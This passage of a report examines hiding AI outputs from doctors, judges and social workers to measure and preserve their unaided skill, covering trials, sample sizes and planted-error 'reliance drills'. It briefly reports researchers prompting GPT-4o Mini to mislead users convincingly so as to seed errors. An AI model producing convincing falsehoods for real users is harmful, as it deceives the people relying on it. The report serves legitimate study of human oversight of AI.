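The rules trained for accuracy improved decisions both for people who enjoy effortful thinking and for those who enjoy it less. The rules trained for learning led to more learning than the accuracy rules only in the second group, and only in the smaller experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that learning gives the software a weaker signal to train on and that none of the available types of help reliably improves learning.

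A rule for withholding AI advice may improve doctors' decisions today without preserving their skills. A hospital would also struggle to train a rule to preserve those skills, because a decline may take months to show.

### Rule and chance compared

| | Withholding by rule | Hiding at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy today | Rises if the rule picks cases in which the output does harm | Falls if the output usually helps, unless experts check the visible outputs more carefully |
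| Practice | Concentrated on one kind of case, usually uncertain ones | A representative mix |
| Predictability | Experts can learn when to expect no help | Experts know the probability but cannot predict the case |
| Measurement | Unaided accuracy on the hidden kind of case only | Unaided accuracy on all eligible cases |

Neither McLaughlin and Spiess nor Agarwal and colleagues tested withholding by rule against withholding at random, so the comparison rests more on reasoning than on direct evidence.

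Practising on uncertain cases could be valuable because the doctor has to think hard about them. But the software's confident errors occur among orders that look routine, and under the rule she never works out a routine dose herself. She may therefore lose the skill to notice when one is wrong.

A predictable rule helps the hospital plan. If the software hides its output only for patients with unstable kidneys, the hospital can make sure a pharmacist is available for them. But doctors may stop checking when a recommendation does appear. Complicated rules may also confuse people. In the hiring game, 376 of the 961 participants who received recommendations got at least one question about their software's rule wrong. The better-designed versions had a clearer advantage among those who answered every question correctly.

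Withholding recommendations by rule gives a biased estimate of doctors' unaided accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 70% of the orders for which the software has low confidence and 95% of the others. If 15% of orders are low-confidence, her unaided accuracy across all orders is about 91%, but a hospital that hid recommendations only on the low-confidence orders would measure 70%. The hospital also couldn't tell how much the recommendations help, because it would have no low-confidence orders with a recommendation shown and no other orders with one hidden.

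### What a missing recommendation reveals

Doctors who know the rule can infer from a missing recommendation that the case was difficult for the software. This can be useful, since a doctor may then order another test or ask a colleague. But because withholding the recommendation also gives her this information, the hospital cannot treat her decision as a sample of how she works on an ordinary case.

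If experts can infer something from a missing score, withholding by rule can also bring back the pressure it was meant to remove. In the example of the judge, the hidden scores are spread evenly around 50%, so a missing score favours neither choice. If the court hid only scores between 60% and 70%, a judge who knew this would read a missing score as a high one and would again fear blame for releasing the defendant. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a hidden score can reveal a particularly high or low risk.

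Withholding by rule also makes the visible recommendations more reliable. Before the rule, 50 of the 1,000 visible doses were wrong, or 5%. With the 150 low-confidence doses hidden, 20 of the remaining 850 are wrong, or 2.4%. The doctor has good reason to trust the visible doses more, but she may then check less and miss more of those 20 errors. An experiment by Noti and Chen, summarised by McLaughlin and Spiess, gives this concern some support, because withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they received. It also improved their accuracy when the software chose well what to withhold, so greater reliance is not always harmful.

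Random hiding avoids these signals if the probability is the same for every order. Clinicians then can't infer anything about the patient or the software's confidence from whether a recommendation appears.

### Combining rule and chance

A hospital can combine the two methods by using a rule to set the probability of hiding a recommendation, then deciding each case at random. Suppose the dosing software hides half of its low-confidence recommendations and 5% of the others. If 150 of 1,000 orders have low-confidence recommendations, it hides about 75 of those and 42 or 43 of the other 850. Doctors get extra practice on difficult patients but still work out some routine doses alone. If the screen shows the same notice in both groups, a doctor who sees it can infer only that there is about a 64% chance the recommendation was low-confidence, compared with 100% under the pure rule.

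The hospital can still estimate unaided accuracy across all 1,000 orders if it logs each order's probability of being hidden and weights each hidden order by the inverse of that probability. A hidden low-confidence order then counts twice, and any other hidden order counts 20 times. For the doctor in the earlier example, this gives the correct figure of about 91% on average. The estimate is less precise than one based on the same number of orders hidden with equal probability, because a few routine orders account for most of the total weight.

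A hospital could also randomise first and write the rule afterwards, as the Harvard researchers did with their 142 participants. It would hide outputs at random for several months, find out which kinds of patients doctors did better with when the outputs were hidden, and then hide them only for those kinds of patients. It could keep hiding a small share of the other outputs at random to check whether the rule still works after a software update or a change of staff.

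A rule built by combining the best recommendation for each case needs to be tested as a whole. McLaughlin and Spiess used their hiring data to pick, for each personality type, the recommendation under which participants had decided best. The resulting rule was identical to a version of the software already in the experiment, which gave its best guess for every applicant except types B and C, for whom it gave no recommendation. Participants with that version had made 78.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 81.6% for the best version. If people reacted to each recommendation separately, the combined rule should have done at least as well as every version tested. Some recommendations may have looked good by chance, or people's reaction to one may depend on which others they receive.

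## How can an organisation measure its experts' dependence?

An organisation can measure dependence by hiding the system's outputs in randomly chosen cases and comparing the decisions experts make with and without them. The comparison shows how much the display changes decisions, and the cases without outputs show whether experts' unaided accuracy is falling from year to year. Neither measure shows directly how often experts catch the system's mistakes, but the organisation can test this by planting errors and counting how many the experts notice.

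### Agreement that the display did not cause

A high acceptance rate may include many decisions that experts would have made anyway, as it did for doctor A in the earlier example. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people switched to it. Neither rate shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

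*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares a Wisconsin judge's bail decisions with software recommendations that the judge saw in only some cases. The decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not. Displaying the recommendation therefore accounts for only about 5.6 percentage points of the agreement (standard error 2.0).

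The hospital in the dosing example can make the same comparison, because its software stores a recommendation for every hidden order.

### Two estimates from the same random draw

For each eligible order, let Y be 1 if the doctor's decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Ȳ is the average of Y over a group of orders, which is the share of right decisions. The first estimate is the causal effect of the display:

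effect of the display = Ȳ(shown) − Ȳ(hidden)

The second is the trend in unaided accuracy:

change in unaided accuracy = Ȳ(hidden, later period) − Ȳ(hidden, earlier period)

If the software reveals its output after the doctor has answered, the hospital has to base Y for a hidden order on her first answer, because the output may have influenced her final one. To measure influence instead of accuracy, the hospital can set Y to 1 whenever the decision matches the stored recommendation. The Wisconsin figure of 5.6 points is an estimate of this kind.

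The two estimates can support opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors chose the right dose in 91% of orders before they had the software.

| | Right doses, output shown | Right doses, output hidden | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Third year | 93% | 86% | 7 points |

The gap in the last column grew because doctors got worse at working alone. A manager who looked only at that column would wrongly conclude that the software had become more useful. Compared with the years before the software, the benefit in the third year is two points, not seven. Detection rates at the Polish colonoscopy clinics followed a similar pattern.

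Randomisation makes the first estimate more reliable than the second, because it makes hidden and shown orders comparable within a period but does not make this year's patients comparable with last year's. If the hospital opens a kidney unit, its orders become harder and unaided accuracy falls even if nobody has lost any skill. The hospital can adjust for the kinds of patients it treats. To attribute a fall to the software, though, it would need a comparison group of doctors who never use it, which the colonoscopy studies lacked.

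### What can distort the estimates

Both estimates assume that what the screen displays for one patient does not affect decisions about another. This assumption fails if a doctor sees "every 24 hours" for one patient and remembers it an hour later when treating a similar patient whose output is hidden. Such spillover usually makes the display look less influential than it is. Hiding some outputs may also make doctors check the visible ones more carefully. That would be good for patients, but the estimate might then not apply to a hospital that always displays outputs.

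Somebody also has to establish the right answer. A pharmacist who uses the same software to work out the right dose will count the software's errors as correct, and one who knows what the doctor saw on the screen may judge the doctor's choice by it. In other fields, the right answer may never be known; an employer, for example, does not find out how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

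Doctors also know when the output is missing, and no experiment can conceal this from them. Some may take more care than usual because they suspect that the hospital is testing them, and others may ask a colleague for help. If the log shows that doctors spend twice as long on orders with the output hidden as they did on all orders before the software arrived, their results on those orders probably overstate how well they would do alone in a normal week.

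### Bail decisions with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Wisconsin experiment as the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in practice. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. Software called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

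The researchers assigned cases by case number instead of by random draw. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate the number because only the clerk knew which one came next. Assignment ran for about 30 months from mid-2017. The published analysis covers the first 12 months, which included 948 cases with the printout and 943 without it.

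The judge released 705 people in each group on a signature, so the scores had almost no effect on how many people had to post bail, though they had some effect on who had to post it.

| Software's recommendation | Judge's decision matched it, scores hidden | Judge's decision matched it, scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release on a signature | 85% | 89% |

A court that monitored only its overall bail rate would have missed this shift.

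To find out whether the decisions got better, the researchers had to deal with missing answers. When the judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the *difference* in error rates between the two groups is still measurable, even though neither error rate is. The figures for new crimes illustrate the method:

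| | Scores hidden | Scores shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |

The first row shows wrongly lenient decisions, which the researchers can count directly. The other kind of error is demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Because assignment was effectively random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases each of these people or wrongly demands bail, so if the share released rises by 0.7 points, the share wrongly made to post bail must fall by the same amount. Together with the fall in wrongly lenient decisions, this means total errors fell by about 1.7 points.

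By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of nine points to a rise of almost six, so the change could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same method and found no significant improvement for any of the three risks. They also estimated that the software alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge's closer agreement with the software therefore does not show that the judge's decisions improved.

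The method assumes that the scores affect the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that one case does not influence the next. To make the second assumption more plausible, the researchers analysed only each person's first arrest in the study. This prevents a score from carrying over to the same person's next hearing, but a judge could still learn from the printouts what the software scores as risky and apply that to cases without a printout. The published results are also interim and concern a single judge, though they fit the wider literature. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews that literature and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

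### Child-protection workers with and without a risk score

In a second trial, the display had a clearer effect. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a Colorado county where teams of about six social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software used each family's records to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years, and displayed the risk as a score from 1 to 20.

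Over 17 months, the researchers randomised 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. The teams knew that the software would hide some families' scores at random. They were free to ignore the scores they saw, but they mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Among the 3,431 children whose families entered the trial in its first year, those with a hidden score later averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. Those with a visible score averaged 0.06 fewer, a reduction of 29%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.01 to 0.11 fewer visits. The researchers chose this first-year sample after registering their plan, but report that the main results also hold in the full sample.

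The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about as many families overall with the score as without it, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that they spent less effort piecing together the family's history and paid more attention to what was new in the current report. An acceptance rate would not have measured this benefit, because the score helped the teams use other information better.

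Spillover was a serious risk, since the average child was the subject of more than two reports during the study. If the software had randomised each report separately, a worker could have remembered a family's score from an earlier report when it was hidden in a later one. The researchers therefore randomised by household, and each family's score stayed either shown or hidden for the rest of the trial. Because families merged and split, the score was still available for 61 children in the group whose scores should have been hidden. The researchers found no sign that children with hidden scores fared worse on days when the teams saw many scores for other families.

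Finally, they divided the trial into three periods to see whether the gap between the groups shrank, as it would if workers learned from the scores and applied what they learned to families without a score. They found no evidence of this. An organisation worried about deskilling could run the same check to see whether the gap widens, which would happen if unaided decisions got worse.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a more recent trial that also found benefits. The trial randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors had a risk score, the children at highest predicted risk received more services and foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

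In all three trials, the researchers withheld scores to create a comparison group, so that they could test whether a tool was worth having. They did not test whether withholding scores remedies over-reliance.

### How many hidden cases it takes

Hiding outputs is simple, but detecting a decline in skill takes many cases. The fall in unaided adenoma detection at the Polish clinics, from 28.4% to 22.4%, is a useful benchmark. The number of hidden cases needed in each period is

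n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two periods. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

A clinic that hides the output in 10% of colonoscopies therefore needs about 8,200 colonoscopies in each period.

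| Share of cases hidden | Total cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16,400 |
| 10% | 8,200 |
| 25% | 3,300 |
| 50% | 1,600 |

A single doctor does too few procedures for this. If she does 500 colonoscopies a year and the clinic hides the AI's output in 50 of them, she needs more than 16 years to accumulate 820 hidden cases, and as long again for the second period. If the clinic instead compares one year with the next, it has about a one in ten chance of detecting a six-point fall. Even after such a fall, her measured rate would stay level or rise more than a quarter of the time. The clinic could reliably detect only a much larger fall, from 28% to roughly 8%.

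Twenty such doctors together reach 820 hidden cases in about ten months. Their combined rate can show that the group is losing skill but not which doctors are, and a steep decline in two of them could go unnoticed in the average. If some doctors declined much more than others, the clinic would also need more cases than the formula gives to draw conclusions about doctors in general.

Errors in the reference answers further increase the number of hidden cases needed. Suppose the organisation measures whether each decision was right, and the reviewers who judge this are wrong in one case in ten, at random. A true fall in accuracy of six percentage points then looks like a fall of 4.8 points, and the number of hidden cases needed rises from about 820 to about 1,440.

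To assess individuals, an organisation needs a measure that provides more information per case. For example, a hospital could record how far a doctor's dose was from the right one, rather than only whether it was right. Once a year, it could also give every doctor the same set of past cases to solve without the software. Differences between patients would then not affect the comparison, although doctors may work more carefully on a test than on a ward.

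### Why plant errors?

The hospital cannot use hidden outputs to measure how often doctors accept wrong advice, because the doctors never saw that advice. It can look for real errors among the outputs it displays, but these are scarce. If a pharmacist reviews 820 orders for which a recommendation was shown, and 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she will find about 16 errors. If doctors caught eight of those, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

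A seeded error is a wrong output or test item that an organisation inserts on purpose to see whether the expert notices it. The organisation knows immediately which items are wrong and can choose how many to insert and how hard they are to spot.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors in the advice that people receive at work. They compare the method to phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. Their main example is an invented clinic where AI drafts replies to patients' emails, and a doctor can edit each draft or send it as it is. The drill has five steps:

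1. **Choose the error.** It should be small enough to pass a careless glance but serious enough to matter. In the clinic, any mistake that could harm a patient's health qualifies, because a doctor writing alone would rarely make one.
2. **Assess the risk.** Most patient emails are not urgent, so a short delay does little harm. The email system blocks sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an immediate reply.
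3. **Run the drill.** In about one email in a thousand, the AI inserts a small piece of false medical information. A doctor who reports it passes. If she tries to send the email, the system stops her and flags her as possibly over-reliant.
4. **Look for harm.** The organisers check that no false information got out, and watch for anxiety among staff and for doctors who start to distrust everything the AI writes. Debriefings explain that AI makes mistakes but can also notice things a doctor would overlook.
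5. **Correct over-reliance.** The doctor learns of her mistake at once. Repeated failures lead to a course on checking advice. If many doctors fail, the clinic may need to redesign the process or even remove the AI.

A language model can generate the errors for a drill. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to mislead the user convincingly. When asked which heart disorder causes a particular sound, the model named the wrong one and gave a plausible reason, although it usually answers correctly without that instruction. This makes drills easy to prepare, but errors that a model makes on request may differ from the ones it makes by accident, so a clinic whose main problem is outdated blood results should plant those in its drills.

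The paper defines over-reliance as following advice on a problem one would have solved better alone. A failed drill does not prove this, because it does not show what the doctor would have written without the advice. Hiding the output on comparable orders can show how often doctors make the same error alone. If doctors sign a certain kind of planted wrong dose 40% of the time, but choose the same wrong dose in only 10% of comparable orders with the output hidden, about 30 of the 40 percentage points are due to the advice.

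One drill per thousand emails also gives little information about any one doctor. A doctor who sends 11,000 AI-drafted emails a year faces about 11 drills. If she catches only half of all errors, she would still catch eight or more of the 11 by luck about one year in nine. A clinic should not discipline anyone on such a record, but it could combine many doctors' results to estimate a catch rate for the group.

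Reliance drills are still a proposal. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two drills followed by feedback. They report no results. The trial would test whether a drill changes behaviour within the hour, but not whether the change lasts.

### Fictional threats in airport luggage

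Airport security has used seeded test items for much longer. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The officer is supposed to flag it like a real threat. A message then tells the officer that the threat was fictional, whether or not they found it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use this technology to measure how well their officers detect threats. Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* traces the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of how to keep radar operators and factory inspectors efficient.

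The method deals with two problems that also affect doctors who supervise reliable software. Real bombs are so rare that officers get almost no feedback on whether they would find one. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they become more inclined to answer that nothing is there. Fictional threats give officers feedback and make targets more frequent.

Organisations can also use projected threats to find out when attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which checkpoint officers became worse at detecting projected threats after ten minutes when their workload was high. The European Union limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, but according to the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes during that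 time.

The checkpoint study shows that projected threats can reveal a decline in performance at work, but showing that they prevent one would require a comparison with officers who never see them. The pictures also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some inserted threats look artificial, which may undermine the method. An officer who learns to recognise the visual flaws could score well on fictional bombs and still miss a real one. Similarly, a doctor might spot a planted dose because its explanation is worded oddly.

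A reliable score for one officer also requires many images. If the officer's true detection rate is 80%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires about 250 projected threats.

Threat image projection changes the X-ray image that an airport officer searches, while a reliance drill changes the advice an expert receives. A hospital could combine the two to test radiologists who use software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. It would insert an old mammogram with a known cancer and switch off the software's mark. The radiologist's response would show whether she still searches areas the software hasn't marked.

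### A false output or a missing one

Testing doctors with false recommendations is riskier than withholding recommendations, because a doctor can see when one is missing but a false one is designed to deceive her. If a hospital issues 100,000 dose recommendations a year and plants an error in one of every thousand, it creates 100 wrong doses. If doctors catch half, they sign the other 50, and the hospital depends on an automatic block to stop them. A block that fails once in a hundred times would let one of the hospital's own planted errors reach a patient about every two years.

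The block also has to take effect before anyone else acts on the dose, because a nurse may read it on the screen and start to prepare it, or the doctor may order it by phone. This is easier for airports, because the bomb exists only in the picture and an officer who misses it lets through a harmless bag. Airports still have to make sure that the inserted picture does not cover a real threat.

| | Hidden output | Seeded false output |
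|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Unaided accuracy and the effect of the display | Share of wrong advice that experts catch |
| How it can harm a patient | The doctor makes a mistake that the software would have prevented | The doctor acts on an error that the hospital planted |
| Main safeguard | Reveal the output after the doctor's first answer | Block the order and correct the error immediately |
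| Effect on trust | The doctor can still believe what the screen displays | The doctor may reject right advice or resent the deception |

Planted errors can also make experts less likely to report real ones. A doctor who finds an outdated creatinine value may assume it is another drill and not warn anyone that the software has a fault. The hospital can prevent this by confirming after every report whether the error was planted.

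Hiding an output is safer in any single case than showing a false one, but a hospital has to do it far more often, and each time a patient loses help that is usually right. Both methods also raise questions of consent and liability. In emergencies, and wherever a wrong decision is irreversible, the hospital can plant errors in a simulator instead. Hunter and colleagues would never run a live drill in nuclear command, because no safeguard there is good enough to justify a false output. A simulator removes the danger, but it measures how people behave when they know they are in one.

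## What does withholding cost, and how often is it worth it?

Hiding a recommendation lowers accuracy whenever experts decide better with it than without it. If the software errs in one case in ten, a modest rise in alertness can make up for that loss. But if it errs in one case in 100, hiding a tenth of its outputs loses more correct decisions than even perfect alertness could recover. Showing the output after the expert has decided avoids most of the loss, but adds about a minute to each case where it was hidden.

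### The break-even catch rate

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose dosing software recommends the right dose in 90% of cases. A doctor who sees the recommendation chooses the right dose in 95% of cases when it is right and 25% when it is wrong. The 25% is her catch rate, and it lies near the bottom of the range that experiments have found. Working alone, she is right in 80% of cases. If the software always displays its output, her accuracy is

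0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 25% = 88%

If the software hides 10% of its outputs at random and never reveals them, her accuracy is

0.90 × 88% + 0.10 × 80% = 87.2%

The hospital loses 0.8 percentage points, or eight right doses in every 1,000 orders. To break even, she has to become more careful with the recommendations she still sees. The catch rate she needs is

c′ = c + [h / (1 − h)] × (D − u) / (1 − a)

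Here c is her current catch rate, h is the share of outputs hidden, D is her accuracy when she always sees the output, u is her unaided accuracy, and a is the software's accuracy. With the figures above, c′ is about 34%.

| | Software right in 90% of cases | Software right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, output always shown | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, 10% of outputs hidden | 87.2% | 92.9% |
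| Loss | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Catch rate needed to break even | 34% | 184% |

In 1,000 orders, the better software makes ten errors, and about nine stay visible when 100 outputs are hidden. The doctor already catches two or three of those nine, so catching them all would save at most seven more patients from a wrong dose. Hiding the 100 outputs means 14 fewer right doses, and making up that loss by catching more errors would take a catch rate of 184%, which is impossible. She could also make it up by rejecting right advice less often, but regular reminders that the software can be wrong seem unlikely to have that effect.

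The 34% target depends on several assumptions. If a more alert doctor also rejects slightly more correct advice, so that her accuracy when the AI is right falls from 95% to 94%, she has to catch 43% of its wrong recommendations. The target is lower if constant display would have made her worse at catching errors. For example, if her catch rate would have fallen from 25% to 16% over the years, keeping it at 24% is enough.

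The calculation also treats every wrong dose as equally harmful. If a wrong recommendation that nobody catches does more than about twice as much harm as any other wrong dose, hiding outputs reduces total harm even if nobody becomes more alert. But switching the software off would then reduce it further.

Doctors may do worse on an order when the AI's advice is hidden than they would if they always worked alone. In another chess experiment, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, the software showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as critical, or gave no help. After being shown the best move, players took longer over the moves that followed and made more mistakes in them. The flags improved the immediate move by less, but led to stronger play afterwards.

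The effect may be smaller on a ward than in chess, because a new patient's order does not continue the last patient's as one chess move continues another. If the effect reduced accuracy on hidden orders from 80% to 77%, the loss would rise to 1.1 points and the required catch rate to 37%.

### Choosing the probability

The loss grows in proportion to the share of outputs hidden. No one knows how alertness depends on that share. But if a hospital has measured how much hiding outputs raises the catch rate, it can rearrange the formula to find the largest share it can hide without lowering overall accuracy.

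| Rise in the catch rate | Largest share to hide, software right in 90% of cases | Largest share to hide, software right in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 35% | 11% | 0.7% |
| From 25% to 50% | 24% | 1.7% |
| From 25% to 100% | 48% | 5% |

A rise from 25% to 50% is optimistic, because the similar gain that followed manual work in the flight simulation soon began to fade. Hiding only 0.7% of outputs would give a doctor who writes 60 orders a day about two unaided orders a week, which may be too few to change how she handles the rest.

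If the aim is to give doctors practice, the hospital should first decide how many unaided cases each doctor needs. With a 2% chance of withholding the AI's advice on each order, the doctor with 60 orders a day gets about six unaided cases a week, while a colleague with five orders a week gets one every ten weeks. The colleague would need a 20% chance to get one a week, and his patients would then bear ten times as much of the expected harm from withholding, per order, as hers.

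The share of cases an organisation must hide for measurement depends on its size. A group of hospitals with 40,000 eligible orders a year can collect the 820 or so hidden cases needed to detect a six-point fall by hiding about 2%, but a small hospital with 4,000 would have to hide about 20%.

Pattern Playground warns that withholding too often defeats the purpose of having the system, and treats how often to withhold as an ongoing decision in which users have a stake. A hospital could start with a 1% or 2% probability of withholding and raise it only if doctors who get more orders with the software's output hidden also catch more of its errors.

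### The value of skill during an outage

Retained skill is most valuable when the software is unavailable. Suppose that doctors' unaided accuracy falls to 70% if they never practise but stays at 80% if they do. Practice then adds ten points during an outage. If the software is down 1% of the time, this raises average accuracy by 0.1 points, while hiding 10% of the less accurate software's outputs lowers it by eight times as much. Practice makes up for that loss only if outages total at least 27 days a year, or 46 days with the more accurate software.

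Few hospitals would tolerate that many ordinary outages, but a hospital may have to do without the software for longer if it finds a serious fault or loses its supplier. One interruption of four and a half months in five years averages 27 days a year.

Nobody has a reliable rate of skill loss to put into this calculation. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits a mathematical model to drops in performance in four fields, including the drop at the Polish colonoscopy clinics, by adjusting how quickly people forget. Each fit uses a single measurement, as the paper acknowledges. A curve with one adjustable number can pass through any single point, so the good fits are no evidence that the model predicts what happens next.

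*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to preserve practice before skill declines. In its model, AI use and skill loss reinforce each other, and the same population can settle into either of two stable states. Practice during AI-assisted work raises the lowest level to which skill can sink, and enough of it leaves only one stable state. The model assumes that people can always regain skill by working alone. According to the paper, though, relearning may become harder after long disuse in some fields, which would make early practice more valuable.

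### Revealing the output after the decision

The software can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by revealing each hidden recommendation once the doctor has entered her own dose. Answering first can make people resist both right and wrong advice. Suppose, then, that on these orders her final dose is right 94% of the time when the recommendation is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong.

| 10% of outputs hidden | Software right in 90% of cases | Software right in 99% of cases |
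|---|---|---|
| Loss if never revealed | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Loss if revealed after her answer | 0.04 points | 0.09 points |
| Catch rate needed if never revealed | 34% | Impossible |
| Catch rate needed if revealed after her answer | 25.4% | 35% |

The reduction in the loss depends on her accepting good advice after she has given her first answer. If she stuck to that answer so often that she was right in only 88% of the cases where the advice was right, the loss with the less accurate software would be about 0.6 points, which is most of the original loss.

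In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's output took about one to one and a half minutes longer per case. At that rate, hiding the output for 100 orders would add about 100 to 150 minutes. This estimate is probably too high for drug doses, because the trial used complex diagnostic cases. Hiding outputs permanently also takes time, since the doctor has to work out the same doses.

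### Time pressure and extra work

Experts can decide as quickly without AI as with it. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues were slightly faster without the AI's predictions, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters took about as long without software as with the more accurate versions. Withholding adds much more work when the software has replaced a person. Suppose AI cuts a clinic's reading workload by 44%, as in the Swedish screening trial. If the clinic hid the AI's output for 10% of women and had two radiologists read those mammograms, the reduction would shrink to about 40%, and the clinic would need about 8% more readings than if it used AI for everyone.

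Time pressure can also change which kind of help works. Poulidis and colleagues argue that flags work only if people have the time and energy to think, whereas a direct instruction is better when speed matters and the system is reliable. Their example is an alert recommending that a pilot change course quickly to avoid a mid-air collision. Hiding such an alert would be reckless, and showing it only after the pilot had chosen a course would be too late.

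### Annoyance and workarounds

According to *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025), the greatest threat to the use of AI in healthcare is clinicians switching off tools they find burdensome or unfit for purpose. The project tested AI tools in simulated consultations with British clinicians. It did not test random hiding, but hiding also adds work. If hiding annoyed one doctor in 20 so much that she stopped using the less accurate software, the hospital would lose a further 0.4 points, half as much again as it loses from the hiding itself.

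Hiding outputs may also damage trust. A doctor could conclude that the hospital doubts either her competence or the software. She is less likely to resent the extra work if she learns something from the comparison afterwards and the hospital does not use her results to discipline her.

A doctor who finds an empty box can also type the patient's details into a chatbot on her phone. She then gets no practice, the details may leave the hospital's control, and the patient's dose depends on a tool the hospital has not checked. The hospital's log would still list the order as unaided. Suppose doctors' unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, but they now consult another AI on 30% of the orders where the suggestion is hidden, and get 88% of those right. The log would show 79.6%, so the hospital would miss almost the whole decline.

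Doctors also have simpler ways round the policy. They can ask a colleague, copy the dose from a similar patient or mark an order as urgent so that it is exempt. The button that displays the recommendation is a safer alternative, but if it is too convenient, they may press it routinely. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants asked the AI for help more often when each request cost them less. Requiring a one-line reason might discourage routine use without leading doctors to use their phones instead. Commit-then-reveal removes much of the temptation to get round the policy, because doctors will see the recommendation moments later.

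### Novices and experts

Hiding the software's output with the same probability for every doctor harms some patients more than others. Suppose a junior doctor is right in 85% of cases with the software and 65% without it, and a senior doctor in 91% and 88%. Permanently hiding 10% of outputs lowers the junior's accuracy by two percentage points and the senior's by 0.3. But the junior has more to learn, and may never acquire the skill if he always works with the software.

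Pattern Playground warns that working unaided can also frustrate people who cannot yet do the task. A junior doctor would therefore need to see the recommendation after answering, with an explanation of any difference between the two and a colleague to ask. Permanently hiding the output makes sense only for doctors who are almost as accurate without it.

Experienced doctors might also do well with a partial output. In the chess experiment, flagging a critical moment gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while weaker players gained less. Dosing software could hide the dose but warn that the patient's kidney function is changing. However, dosing software cannot always identify critical moments reliably, as the chess software could.

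### May a hospital hide useful advice from a patient's doctor?

The objection to withholding is that it puts a patient at risk largely for the benefit of other people. The software has calculated a dose that is probably right, and the hospital hides it from the doctor to keep her competent. If she then prescribes a wrong dose, her patient may be harmed. Withholding can have serious consequences. In the Colorado child-protection trial, children whose risk scores stayed hidden later had more hospital visits for injuries. The researchers did not know this when they started, but a county that went on hiding scores after such a result would have to justify it.

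One reply is that patients already bear some risk so that doctors can be trained. Junior doctors learn by treating real people, because otherwise nobody could treat patients in 20 years' time. This comparison supports commit-then-reveal much better than hiding the recommendation for good, because a junior doctor normally has a supervisor who can step in before a mistake does harm, while a doctor whose software never reveals its recommendation has no such backup.

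The hospital may also be able to train doctors without involving patients. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper on medical training, discusses several developmental harms and considers deskilling the most straightforward to remedy in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. Doctors could practise on past cases. If a doctor writes 60 orders a day and spends an extra minute on each of the six for which the AI's output is hidden, she loses half an hour in a five-day week. She could instead spend that time on old cases chosen for their difficulty.

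Feedback is another alternative to withholding. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people used an AI assistant and received feedback meant to make them think about how much of the work to hand over. On a later test without AI, they scored close to a group that had not used it. If such methods preserve skill as well as withholding does, the need for practice alone does not justify hiding outputs from doctors treating real patients. But practice on old cases cannot show what doctors do on a busy ward, and it may not make them more careful with the next live recommendation.

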